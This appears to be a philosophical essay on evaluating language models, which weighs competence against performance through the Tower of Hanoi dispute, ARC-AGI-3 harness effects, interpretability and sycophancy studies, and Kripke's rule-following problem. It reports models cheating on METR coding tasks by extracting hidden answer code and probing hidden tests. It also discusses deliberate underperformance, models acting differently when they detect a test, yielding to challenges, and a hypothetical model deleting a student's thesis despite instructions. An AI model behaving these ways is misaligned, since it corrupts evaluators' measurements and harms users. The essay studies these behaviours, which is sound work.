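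How well a language model performs can depend heavily on how much computation it is allowed. Millière and Rathkopf discuss an experimental model, built by Geiping and colleagues, that can repeat an internal calculation many times before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone putting glow sticks in jars to make lamps, who needed larger jars because the ___ were too big. After a few repetitions the model favoured "jars", and after more it favoured "glow sticks". Nobody had retrained it in between, so its first answer was poor evidence that it couldn't solve the problem.

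Finding one set of conditions in which a model reliably does a task can be enough to show that it has the ability. To show that it lacks the ability, testers would have to rule out every set of conditions, and there is always another prompt to try, just as there was always another belief that might make Neil mistake a currawong for a magpie. Models may also underperform deliberately. If skilled testers have tried many different approaches and all have failed, they have good reason to think the model can't do the task, though this doesn't prove it.

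### Fair comparisons with people

Psychologists make allowances for students who are nervous or tired. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argued that researchers had neglected to do the same for machines, which may fail because a superficial constraint keeps them from showing what they can do. Firestone focused on image classifiers and called for "species-fair" comparisons, in which people and machines face equivalent constraints.

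Andrew Lampinen gave an early demonstration with language models in 2023. Lakretz and colleagues had found that people did better than models at matching verbs to distant subjects in nested sentences. For example, "The mice that the cat that the dog chased bit" has to continue with "were", although the two nearest nouns are singular. But as Millière and Rathkopf recount, the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the sentences. When Lampinen put a few examples in the models' prompts, the models did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

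A few example sentences could hardly have taught English grammar to models that didn't already have it, and the examples were meant to match the help that people had received.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) points out a possible double standard in how people and language models are compared. Linguists often dismiss people's mistakes with complicated sentences as lapses in performance, while critics of language models count similar mistakes by the models as evidence of incompetence. We should discount both kinds of mistake if they come from interference with an underlying ability, and count both if people's competence is closer to their performance than linguists have assumed.

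To apply this even-handedly, we have to say which causes of failure count as interference. Millière and Rathkopf suggest that a failure doesn't show a lack of competence if it is caused by parts of the system that contribute nothing to its normal successes. They cite a network that Nanda and colleagues trained on modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. The network had developed a general method, but answers it had memorized earlier still spoiled its results on new questions until further training removed them. The network was like the pupil who could carry digits but had taken a drug that blocked the mechanism.

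Smith fails this test because her wrong answers come from the same procedure as her right ones, so on this view she is not competent at addition. That seems correct about what she can do, even if she *means* addition by "+". We can say that somebody lacks an ability without settling what she means, so testers of models can avoid some of the dispositionalist's problems.

Anyone who measures a model's competence by its best elicited behaviour has to decide what the ability includes. In one dispute about reasoning by analogy, models had to work out that if ABC changes to ABE, then MNO changes to MNQ. Webb and colleagues found that models did at least as well as the average person on such problems. Lewis and Mitchell shuffled the alphabet, found that the models did worse, and took this to show that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the shuffled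 version required counting, which models did badly unless they could run a program. An experiment could show that poor counting caused the failures, but not whether counting through an unfamiliar alphabet is part of reasoning by analogy or a separate skill that got in the way.

### What it is for a model to try

A philosophical account of these practices comes from Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* Roughly, a model can do something if it would reliably succeed when it "tried". This adapts an old analysis of human abilities, on which a person can swim if she would swim if she tried to. Their full statement, slightly simplified, is:

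A model can do X if and only if there are some background conditions in which, across a range of suitable questions, it reliably succeeds in doing X when its output is best explained by its being directed at doing X.

The background conditions include the prompt, the way the program chooses tokens, and any other software around the model. Because the definition requires only that *some* conditions work, a model doesn't lose an ability when a tester chooses a bad prompt. It also keeps the ability when a developer adds a filter that blocks certain answers, just as a glass stays fragile when wrapped in a blanket. However, the model and filter together may no longer be able to produce those answers.

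The clause about trying excludes accidental successes. Suppose a tester writes, "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" The model replies 57, which is the right sum, but it would have given the same reply if she had asked for 24 + 34.

Harding and Sharadin use this kind of variation to define trying. An output is directed at addition if it changes when we change the numbers and stays the same when we change only the wording, such as by writing "plus" instead of "+". When they say that a model is trying to add, they mean that addition explains its output better than other descriptions do, because it better predicts what the model would have produced in other cases. They don't claim that the model has intentions in the way a person does.

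When developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, it attempts some tasks less often but may be just as likely to succeed when it does attempt them. A tester who counted every refusal as a failure would underestimate what the model could do with a different prompt.

Systematic mistakes are harder to account for. Imagine a model that always adds as Smith does, without carrying. Its answers change with the numbers but not the wording, so it passes the test for trying to add. It also passes the test for trying to do carryless addition, which predicts its answers better. If we therefore decide that it was trying to do carryless addition, its answer of 28 to 19 + 19 isn't a failed attempt to add, because it isn't an attempt to add. Harding and Sharadin recommend discarding outputs that aren't attempts, so we would have to discard all of this model's answers and have no evidence about whether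 it can add.

They would not conclude that it can. They warn against ascribing an ability based on very few attempts, and they accept that their behavioural test may be inadequate and that researchers may have to look inside the model. But if we readily redescribe mistakes as successes at some other task, fewer mistakes count as evidence of inability. A tester can often avoid the question by reporting that the model didn't produce correct sums in any of the conditions she tried, which is all that someone who wants to use it for bookkeeping needs to know.

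### The Tower of Hanoi

A dispute that began in June 2025 shows how hard it can be to tell whether a model lacked an ability or a fair opportunity to show it. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, on puzzles whose difficulty could be adjusted in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third as a spare. The player may move only one disk at a time and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one.

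A simple rule solves the puzzle for N disks. The solver moves the top N − 1 disks to the spare peg, then the largest disk to its destination, then the N − 1 disks on top of it. Each added disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N disks require at least 2^N − 1 moves. Three disks take 7 moves and ten take 1,023.

The other puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers, rearranging stacks of blocks, and getting pairs of people across a river in a small boat. The researchers tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models with and without extended reasoning, and also OpenAI's o3-mini. They allowed Claude and DeepSeek up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts by each model at each level of difficulty, using a simulator to check every move.

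On easy puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well as the reasoning models or better. The reasoning models did better on puzzles of medium difficulty, but every model's accuracy fell to zero on the hardest. As the puzzles approached that point, the reasoning models also began to produce less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues also reported that giving the models an explicit algorithm did not help. They concluded that these models had not developed problem-solving abilities that generalize.

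*Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) replied that the test had measured how much text the models could write out. As evidence, it reported a preliminary test on the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi that asked for a short program to print the solution. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did this with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens. The *Comment* also argued that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty, since each move in the Tower of Hanoi is easy to work out. Models could make more than a hundred correct moves in that puzzle and still fail at others with much shorter solutions.

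The output limit explains failures with very tall towers. Fifteen disks take 32,767 moves, so a model that needed only three tokens for each move would exceed a budget of 64,000 tokens. But *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which revisited two of the puzzles, places the original study's sharp drop in performance at about eight disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens at ten tokens a move, which is a small fraction of the budget.

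Occasional slips might explain the collapse instead. Suppose a model knows the method and makes each move correctly 99% of the time, as Jones does with the columns of a long sum. Its chance of finishing without an error would fall like this:

| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

A small, constant error rate would therefore look like a sudden collapse at about the height where the models failed, even if their grasp of the puzzle hadn't changed. This is only an illustration, and it doesn't explain why the models began to write less reasoning. We could test it by measuring the error rate per move at different heights. If the rate rises as the tower gets taller, a constant error rate isn't the whole explanation.

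It is also unclear how much the computer programs show. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise in programming courses, so a model could have reproduced a solution from its training data. Even if it didn't, writing down a method and carrying it out are different abilities. A person might explain long division perfectly and still be unable to divide two forty-digit numbers without a mistake. Shojaee and colleagues tested whether the models could execute a long plan, and their critics tested whether the models could state one, so both results could be right. The critics showed that a model's failure to list the moves doesn't establish that it can't find the solution.

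The river puzzle had a plainer fault, which is that some versions had no solution. The boat held three people whenever there were more than three pairs, and a boat that size is too small for six or more pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* criticizes the original study for including these cases. No elicitation could have produced a right answer to them, and a person would also have scored zero, so they should not count against the models. Any failures on the solvable versions still count.

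### One model, two harnesses

The models in that dispute are now old, but the performance of newer ones depends at least as much on test conditions. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple puzzle games without instructions, so players have to discover the rules and the goal by trial and error. A model's score is based on the number of actions it takes compared with the number that people took.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did badly on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark at first. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that the official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action, leaving only its past moves and some brief notes. When the record grew too long, the harness also dropped the oldest part. OpenAI then kept the reasoning and summarised older material instead of dropping it, and the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.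 OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

A developer has an interest in blaming the harness for a low score, but the organization that runs the benchmark later found an even larger effect with a newer model. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% at best with the Standard harness, in which a model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. With a harness that preserves the model's reasoning and condenses long records, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost less.

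The amount of reasoning mattered much less than the harness. With the second harness, Astra scored 96.7% even with no extra reasoning, well above its best score with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% with no extra reasoning and only 17.5% on the next reasoning setting up. So testers have to try more generous conditions rather than assume they always produce better behaviour.

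Neither of Astra's two scores is more real than the other. ARC Prize says that its two harnesses measure different things. The Standard harness compares models from different companies using the same minimal equipment, and the other measures how well a model does with the equipment its developer designed for it. Harding and Sharadin favour the second approach for comparing abilities, since identical conditions may hinder one model more than another, but it requires giving each model the same chance to do its best. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including its own writers, had compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness.

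Comparisons with people raise Firestone's question again. A person playing these games remembers what she was just thinking, so a harness that preserves reasoning seems closer to her situation than one that deletes it. ARC Prize also describes a third arrangement, in which Astra could write and run its own programs. Astra built a maze solver for one game and added tools to handle guards and patrols. The human testers had no such help, so ARC Prize treats the results as the joint performance of the model and its tools.

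### When the model cheats

A model with more freedom can also succeed in ways that nobody wanted to measure. The research group METR estimates a model's *50% time horizon*, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. METR uses more than 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

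In June 2026, METR (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated at a higher rate than any public model it had tested with the same harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, it submitted work that was designed to reveal the hidden tests. The estimate of its time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts:

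| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. It usually counts cheating as failure. This is reasonable for measuring how much work the model will do properly, but it may underestimate what the model could have done if it had not looked for a shortcut. Counting cheating as success credits the model with solving problems it avoided, although finding a hidden answer can take considerable skill.

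Harding and Sharadin's analysis supports discarding runs in which the model cheats, because an output directed at finding the answer key is not an attempt at the task. When METR discarded such runs, it had no data left for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If the model tended to cheat on tasks it couldn't do honestly, the remaining tasks would also be unusually easy for it. METR could instead try to elicit more honest attempts, since it thinks the wording of the instructions affects how often models cheat. It would then be choosing conditions that affect what the model attempts as well as how well it does.

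### Help that supplies the skill

If testers may choose any conditions, every model will count as able to do any task, just as a tortoise could beat a hare if we made it bigger and faster. The simplest case is a prompt that contains the answer. A model that copies 4803 from its prompt has not shown that it can add 2975 and 1828. Harding and Sharadin exclude this case because the model would give the same output if the numbers in the question changed.

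Unlimited attempts are a less obvious form of help. Harding and Sharadin imagine a program that picks every token at random. It could produce any answer, including the right one, but it has hardly any real abilities. For this reason, *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) requires a minimum probability of success before it counts a problem as within a model's capability. A model that solves a problem once in a thousand attempts has a better than 99% chance of being right at least once in 5,000 attempts, but someone or something still has to pick out the right answer. If a proof-checking program can do that, the model and the checker together can solve the problem. If a tester does it by consulting the answer key, she has supplied part of the skill.

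The hardest cases involve training. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) distinguishes *latent* capabilities, which researchers can bring out by prompting a model or steering its internal activity, from *absent* ones, which the model can acquire only through explicit training. The distinction is useful, but we can't always tell from the method of elicitation which kind we have found. A model can learn a new notation from a long prompt, and a little training may only get it to use an ability it already had. Harding and Sharadin treat a model that has been trained further as a new model. They allow that success after very little training is indirect evidence that the old model had the ability too, and they suggest that the amount of computing required could measure how hard the ability was to bring out.

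Both the content and the amount of training help show whether it created an ability or revealed one the model already had. Suppose a model gets every ten-digit sum wrong. Its developers train it on fifty short sums, none of which involves carrying, and it then gets nearly all the ten-digit sums right. The examples can't have taught it to carry, so it probably had a method already and had been failing for some other reason, such as the format of the answers. If it improves only after thousands of long sums with the carries written out, the training more likely created the ability. Similarly, reminding a pupil to carry helps only if she already knows how. There may be no sharp boundary between the two cases.

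## Whether ideal conditions for a model's meaning or intentions are circular

Suppose a company lets a language model manage a computer, instructs it "Do not delete user files", and asks it to free up disk space. The model deletes a thesis that a student had saved in a folder for temporary files. We might ask about the model's *capability*, meaning whether it can free up space without deleting anyone's files. We might ask about its *uptake*, meaning which rule it took from the instruction. That rule might protect everything a person has made, or only the user's home folder. Or we might ask about *word meaning*, meaning what "user files" stands for when the model reports "I deleted no user files".

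To measure capability, the evaluator sets the standard of success. She lists the files the student made, keeps the list where the model can't reach it, and compares it with the disk afterwards. She also decides whether overwriting a file counts as deleting it. She can specify the test conditions by the exact prompt and software settings, and vary them to bring out the model's best performance. She can do all this without knowing what the model takes the instruction to mean, so her account of good conditions isn't circular.

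For uptake, the standard for a mistake is what we are trying to find. Deleting the thesis was a mistake if the model's rule protects whatever a person has made, but it was allowed if the rule protects only the home folder. If earlier tests kept all the user's files in the home folder, the model's record fits both rules, much as Jones's past sums fit both addition and quaddition. Defining the model's rule as the one it follows in ideal conditions, when nothing prevents it from doing what it understood, doesn't help us find the rule, because we can't tell whether those conditions hold until we know what the model understood.

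We might ask the model what the instruction required. Suppose it answers, "Not to delete anything a person has made." This conflicts with its deletion of the thesis, so we need a reason to trust the answer more than the deletion. We are also relying on what the words in its answer mean, so we need an account of word meaning too.

### Right answers without the rule

In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to the testing of language models. A model's training data is a finite history of use, and a benchmark adds only finitely many more cases, so a good score doesn't show which rule the model has acquired. They reject an appeal to dispositions because we could still ask how anyone knows that the model is disposed to compute plus rather than quus. An evaluator mostly needs an answer to this question about evidence, whereas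 Boghossian asks what would make either answer true.

Some of their results look like quaddition. Small models that had learned addition from examples correctly answered nearly all sums no longer than their training examples, but their accuracy collapsed on longer ones.

Barman and colleagues also gave larger models an explicit rule for adding one column at a time and asked them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. It must have reached the other 66 answers differently, or made errors in its steps that didn't affect the total. So even when we tell a model which rule to use, right answers are weak evidence that it followed the rule.

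With 35-digit numbers, Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell to 39%. As with the Tower of Hanoi, a constant rate of slips could explain much of this. It would lower a model's accuracy from 90% on five-digit sums to about 48% on 35-digit sums (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). By the same calculation, Llama-3.1-70B should have fallen from 82% to 25%, but it fell to 0%, so it seems to have had some further difficulty with long sums.

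Barman and colleagues chose tasks in which "the correct extension of each rule is independently specified", so their experiments measure capability. The experiments show that a model can't reliably add long numbers by a given method, but not whether it adopted that method and carried it out badly or adopted a different one. A test with still longer numbers would also be finite, so their own argument would apply to it.

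### Contexts in place of beliefs

Boghossian argued that almost any stimulus can cause almost any belief in someone with suitable background beliefs. Neither he nor Barman and colleagues extend this argument to language models, but we can make a parallel argument by replacing the background beliefs with the model's *context*, the text it takes as input when it produces an output.

A model can produce almost any output for a given input, depending on the text that came before. It might delete the thesis because an earlier message said that everything in the temporary folder was a duplicate, because a company handbook defined "user files" as files in the home folder, or because someone had told it to obey the administrator and the administrator had asked it to delete the thesis. If we want its behaviour in ideal conditions to show which rule it adopted, those conditions must exclude every context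 that would mislead it. There seem to be endlessly many such contexts, and we recognize them as misleading by their content.

The parallel fails in an important respect, because a model's context window has a maximum length. If there are 100,000 possible tokens and room for 1,000 of them, there are 10^5,000 ways to fill the window. Nobody could write them all down, but the number is finite, and we can identify each context by its tokens without interpreting them. We can also check that a context lacks a certain message by searching for its characters, without a theory of belief, whereas we can't check for Neil's trust in the Pope this way.

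A model also retains a great deal from training that doesn't appear in its context. But engineers can copy the numbers that store it and run the same model on the same text as often as they like. We can therefore describe the model's whole situation in non-semantic terms.

We still have to decide which contexts count. The handbook's definition and the false message about duplicates both lead to the loss of the thesis. We would call the definition a clarification and the message misleading, but only because we have some idea of what the instruction meant. A list of approved contexts could consist entirely of tokens and still be circular, just as the choice of a paddock full of horses for Neil was.

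An evaluator has an advantage over Kripke's dispositionalist because she can assume that people mean things by their words. She can exclude every context that contains a statement English speakers would understand as saying something false, without assuming anything about what the model means. But the model can still make mistakes in the contexts that remain. A context might say truly that 99% of the files in the temporary folder are disposable, and the model might then delete the thesis with the rest. If the evaluator keeps removing contexts until the model does what the instruction means in English, she has assumed that the model adopted the English meaning.

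### Conditions of use

The company can avoid selecting contexts by their results if it stipulates the opening instructions, tools and settings with which it will use the model. The model's rule is then whatever it reliably follows there. This isn't circular, but it makes every regular mistake in those conditions correct. If the model always deletes theses from temporary folders when the disk is full, then its rule permits this. Another company could use the same model with different tools and get a different rule, and Guardo's question about drunk and sober speakers would apply to the choice between the two rules.

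We also can't assume that a test reproduces the conditions of use. *Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to distinguish tests from ordinary use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that a model that detects a test may behave well because of it, or behave badly because its actions in a simulation have no consequences. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, given the internal activity of any of six models on one test prompt and one ordinary prompt, could tell which was the test more than 70% of the time. This shows that the information is present in the model, but not that it affects what the model does. In a study of 37 open models, *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that a model's ability to detect a test can be a poor guide to whether it behaves differently in one.

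Suppose our model deletes the thesis in a test but spares it in ordinary use. It might have adopted a rule that allows the deletion but act more cautiously when the stakes are real. Or it might have understood the instruction correctly and taken the thesis in the test to be a prop that belonged to nobody. An evaluator might decide to count only the runs in which the model doesn't think it is in a test, but that condition is circular because it refers to the content of the model's thoughts. She could instead use the classifier's score, since researchers can train a classifier on prompts whose origin they know. That would let her pick out runs without circularity, but she would still need to explain why those runs reveal the model's rule.

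### Mechanisms inside the model

Researchers can inspect a neural network more thoroughly than a brain, but even this may not reveal a single rule that the network follows. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested whether the usual methods lead to a single explanation. They trained networks small enough to search exhaustively, including one that computed "exclusive or", which gives 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Many different parts of that network could do the whole job alone, and each part had several consistent interpretations. The researchers also tested two candidate algorithms, and both matched the network perfectly. When they changed a step in either algorithm and made the corresponding change in the network, the outputs still agreed.

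We can still tell which *function* the network computes, because "exclusive or" has only four possible pairs of inputs and we can check them all. The uncertainty is about how the network gets its answers. But with addition, or with an instruction about files, we can't check every case, so we were hoping to learn from the mechanism what the rule implies for the rest.

*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, under mild conditions, any algorithm matches any network perfectly if the translation between them is complicated enough. In its experiments, the match was nearly perfect even for networks with random settings, which had learned nothing. So if there is no limit on the translation, a perfect match is no evidence that a network uses the algorithm.

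The obvious remedy is to allow only simple translations, such as linear ones. This restriction doesn't presuppose any content, because linearity is a mathematical property. There is also some evidence for it. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), there is no known case of a pretrained large language model encoding such a variable non-linearly, although some small networks do so. With this restriction, researchers might discover that our model checks whether a file is in the home folder before deleting it. That would be very useful to the company, but it wouldn't settle whether the check is a faulty way of protecting what people have made or a sound way of protecting the home folder, just as Smith's procedure could be either faulty addition or sound carryless addition.

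### Answers after a challenge

A model may also revise its answers, so perhaps its rule is the one that fits the answers it keeps when challenged. In *SycEval*, Fanous, Goldberg and colleagues (2025) challenged GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on questions in mathematics and medicine. The models changed between right and wrong answers in 58.19% of cases, going from wrong to right in 43.52% and from right to wrong in 14.66%. Fanous and colleagues count both kinds of change as *sycophancy*, a tendency to agree with the user at the expense of independent reasoning.

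Each challenge argued for the opposite verdict, so a model that had answered wrongly was given an argument for the right answer. It might have switched its answer because the argument was good or because it tends to yield when challenged. *FIGS* (2026) objects that this method labels yielding without new evidence the same way as accepting a valid correction.

Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, used a challenge that contained no argument at all: "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" He put it to small open models after each multiple-choice question and varied how much they could write before they answered again. For two of them, the results on general-knowledge questions were as follows:

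| Model | Reply limit (tokens) | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers repaired | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 96 | 8.4% | 12.3% | −1.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 1,024 | 13.6% | 43.2% | +5.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 96 | 13.0% | 21.8% | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,024 | 12.6% | 43.1% | +3.8 |

Whether a challenge helps overall also depends on how many answers were right to begin with. Lee gives the change in accuracy as:

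(1 − a)c − ak

Here a is the share of first answers that were right, c the share of wrong answers that the model corrected, and k the share of right answers that it abandoned. For Qwen3-4B, a was 66%, so with long replies its accuracy rose by 0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136, or about 5.7 points.

Some research finds that challenges do not help. *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that challenges without an argument led models to abandon right answers but not to correct wrong ones. It studied question answering in conversation, including short factual answers, and reconsidering may help a model less with a fact than with a problem it can work through. *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025) notes that models often give in to a user's challenge in a later turn, although they judge more reliably when they see both answers side by side.

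So the answer a model settles on depends on how long it may write and how we present the alternative. Longer replies are better if we want more right answers, but we know this only because we have an answer key, and we have no such key for uptake. Suppose the model at first spares the thesis, a user says "That isn't a user file. Are you sure?", and the model deletes it. The model has corrected itself if its rule protects only the home folder, but it has wrongly given in to the user if its rule protects whatever a person has made.

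Correcting a wrong answer and abandoning a right one may have different causes inside a model. Lee trained a classifier to predict when a model would change its answer, using only questions the model had first answered wrongly. The classifier also helped predict when the model would abandon a right answer if replies were short, which suggests that a single tendency to change could lie behind both, but it didn't help if replies were long. Lee needed the answer key to separate the two kinds of case, which is a problem for a dispositionalist who hopes to use a difference in their causes.

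He also found that, with long replies, OLMo-2 7B opened 80% of its responses by conceding the point, with phrases such as "You're right", but abandoned only 19.7% of its correct answers. It seems natural to say that "You're right" kept its usual English meaning and that the model often didn't act on it. If the meaning were determined by what the model did next, the phrase would hardly express agreement.

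### Borrowed meaning

On this view, a model's words take their meaning from the people who already use them, so we don't need ideal conditions for the model. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, describe a student, Luke, who knows nothing about the mathematician Peano except a false sentence he has read, which says that Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete. Gödel proved this, but when Luke repeats the sentence, he says something false about Peano, because his use of the name traces back through other speakers to Peano. Ants that happened to trace the same sentence in the sand would say nothing, because their marks have no such connection to him.

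A language model learns from text that people wrote, so its words have a similar history. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that this may be enough for the words to refer to things the model has never encountered. Error is then easy to explain. A model that never carried when adding would still mean addition by "+", and its statement "I deleted no user files" is false if the student's thesis counts as a user file in English. The account assumes that people's words have meaning, so it doesn't answer Kripke's sceptic, but it isn't circular as an account of what a model's words mean.

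Mandelkern and Linzen leave open whether models belong to our linguistic community, which may require at least an implicit intention to use words as others do. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that Putnam also required such intentions. In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* (2025), Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that models can't have them. They cite Kripke's example of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark, and so is no longer referring to the emperor. A word's history therefore doesn't settle what it refers to unless the speaker intends to use it as others have. Intentions also determine whether "a bat is stuck in the window" is about an animal or a piece of sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye say that a model encodes "bat" the same way for both, and that training gives it at most an intention to predict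 the next token.

The point about "bat" is weaker than it looks, because a model starts from the same list of numbers for the word in every text but then adjusts them according to the surrounding words. Hattiangadi and Schoubye also imagine a community whose sentences look just like English but mean something different. A model trained on its texts would end up with the same settings as one trained on ours. This counts against the view that models are sensitive to meaning itself. Mandelkern and Linzen can accept it, because on their view two speakers can be alike inside and still refer to different things if their words have different histories. The requirement of an intention to defer is a more serious difficulty for them. If deferring means having an intention with a certain content, we have to establish the model's intentions before it can borrow any meanings, and we face the question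 of uptake again.

Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, avoids this problem by not appealing to the model's own meaning or intentions. He argues that people alone decide whether an output is correct and bear responsibility for it, and that no fact about a system in isolation could settle whether the output is correct. On this view, the company and its users determine what "Do not delete user files" requires, and the model violated it by deleting the thesis, regardless of what was happening inside the model.

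That is enough to say that the model did wrong. But a model's words could mean the same as ours while a different rule guides its actions, just as a person can repeat an instruction word for word and still misunderstand it. The company also wants to know whether the model will delete the next thesis it finds in a temporary folder. The company can't work that out from borrowed meaning, because the answer depends on what the model is disposed to do.
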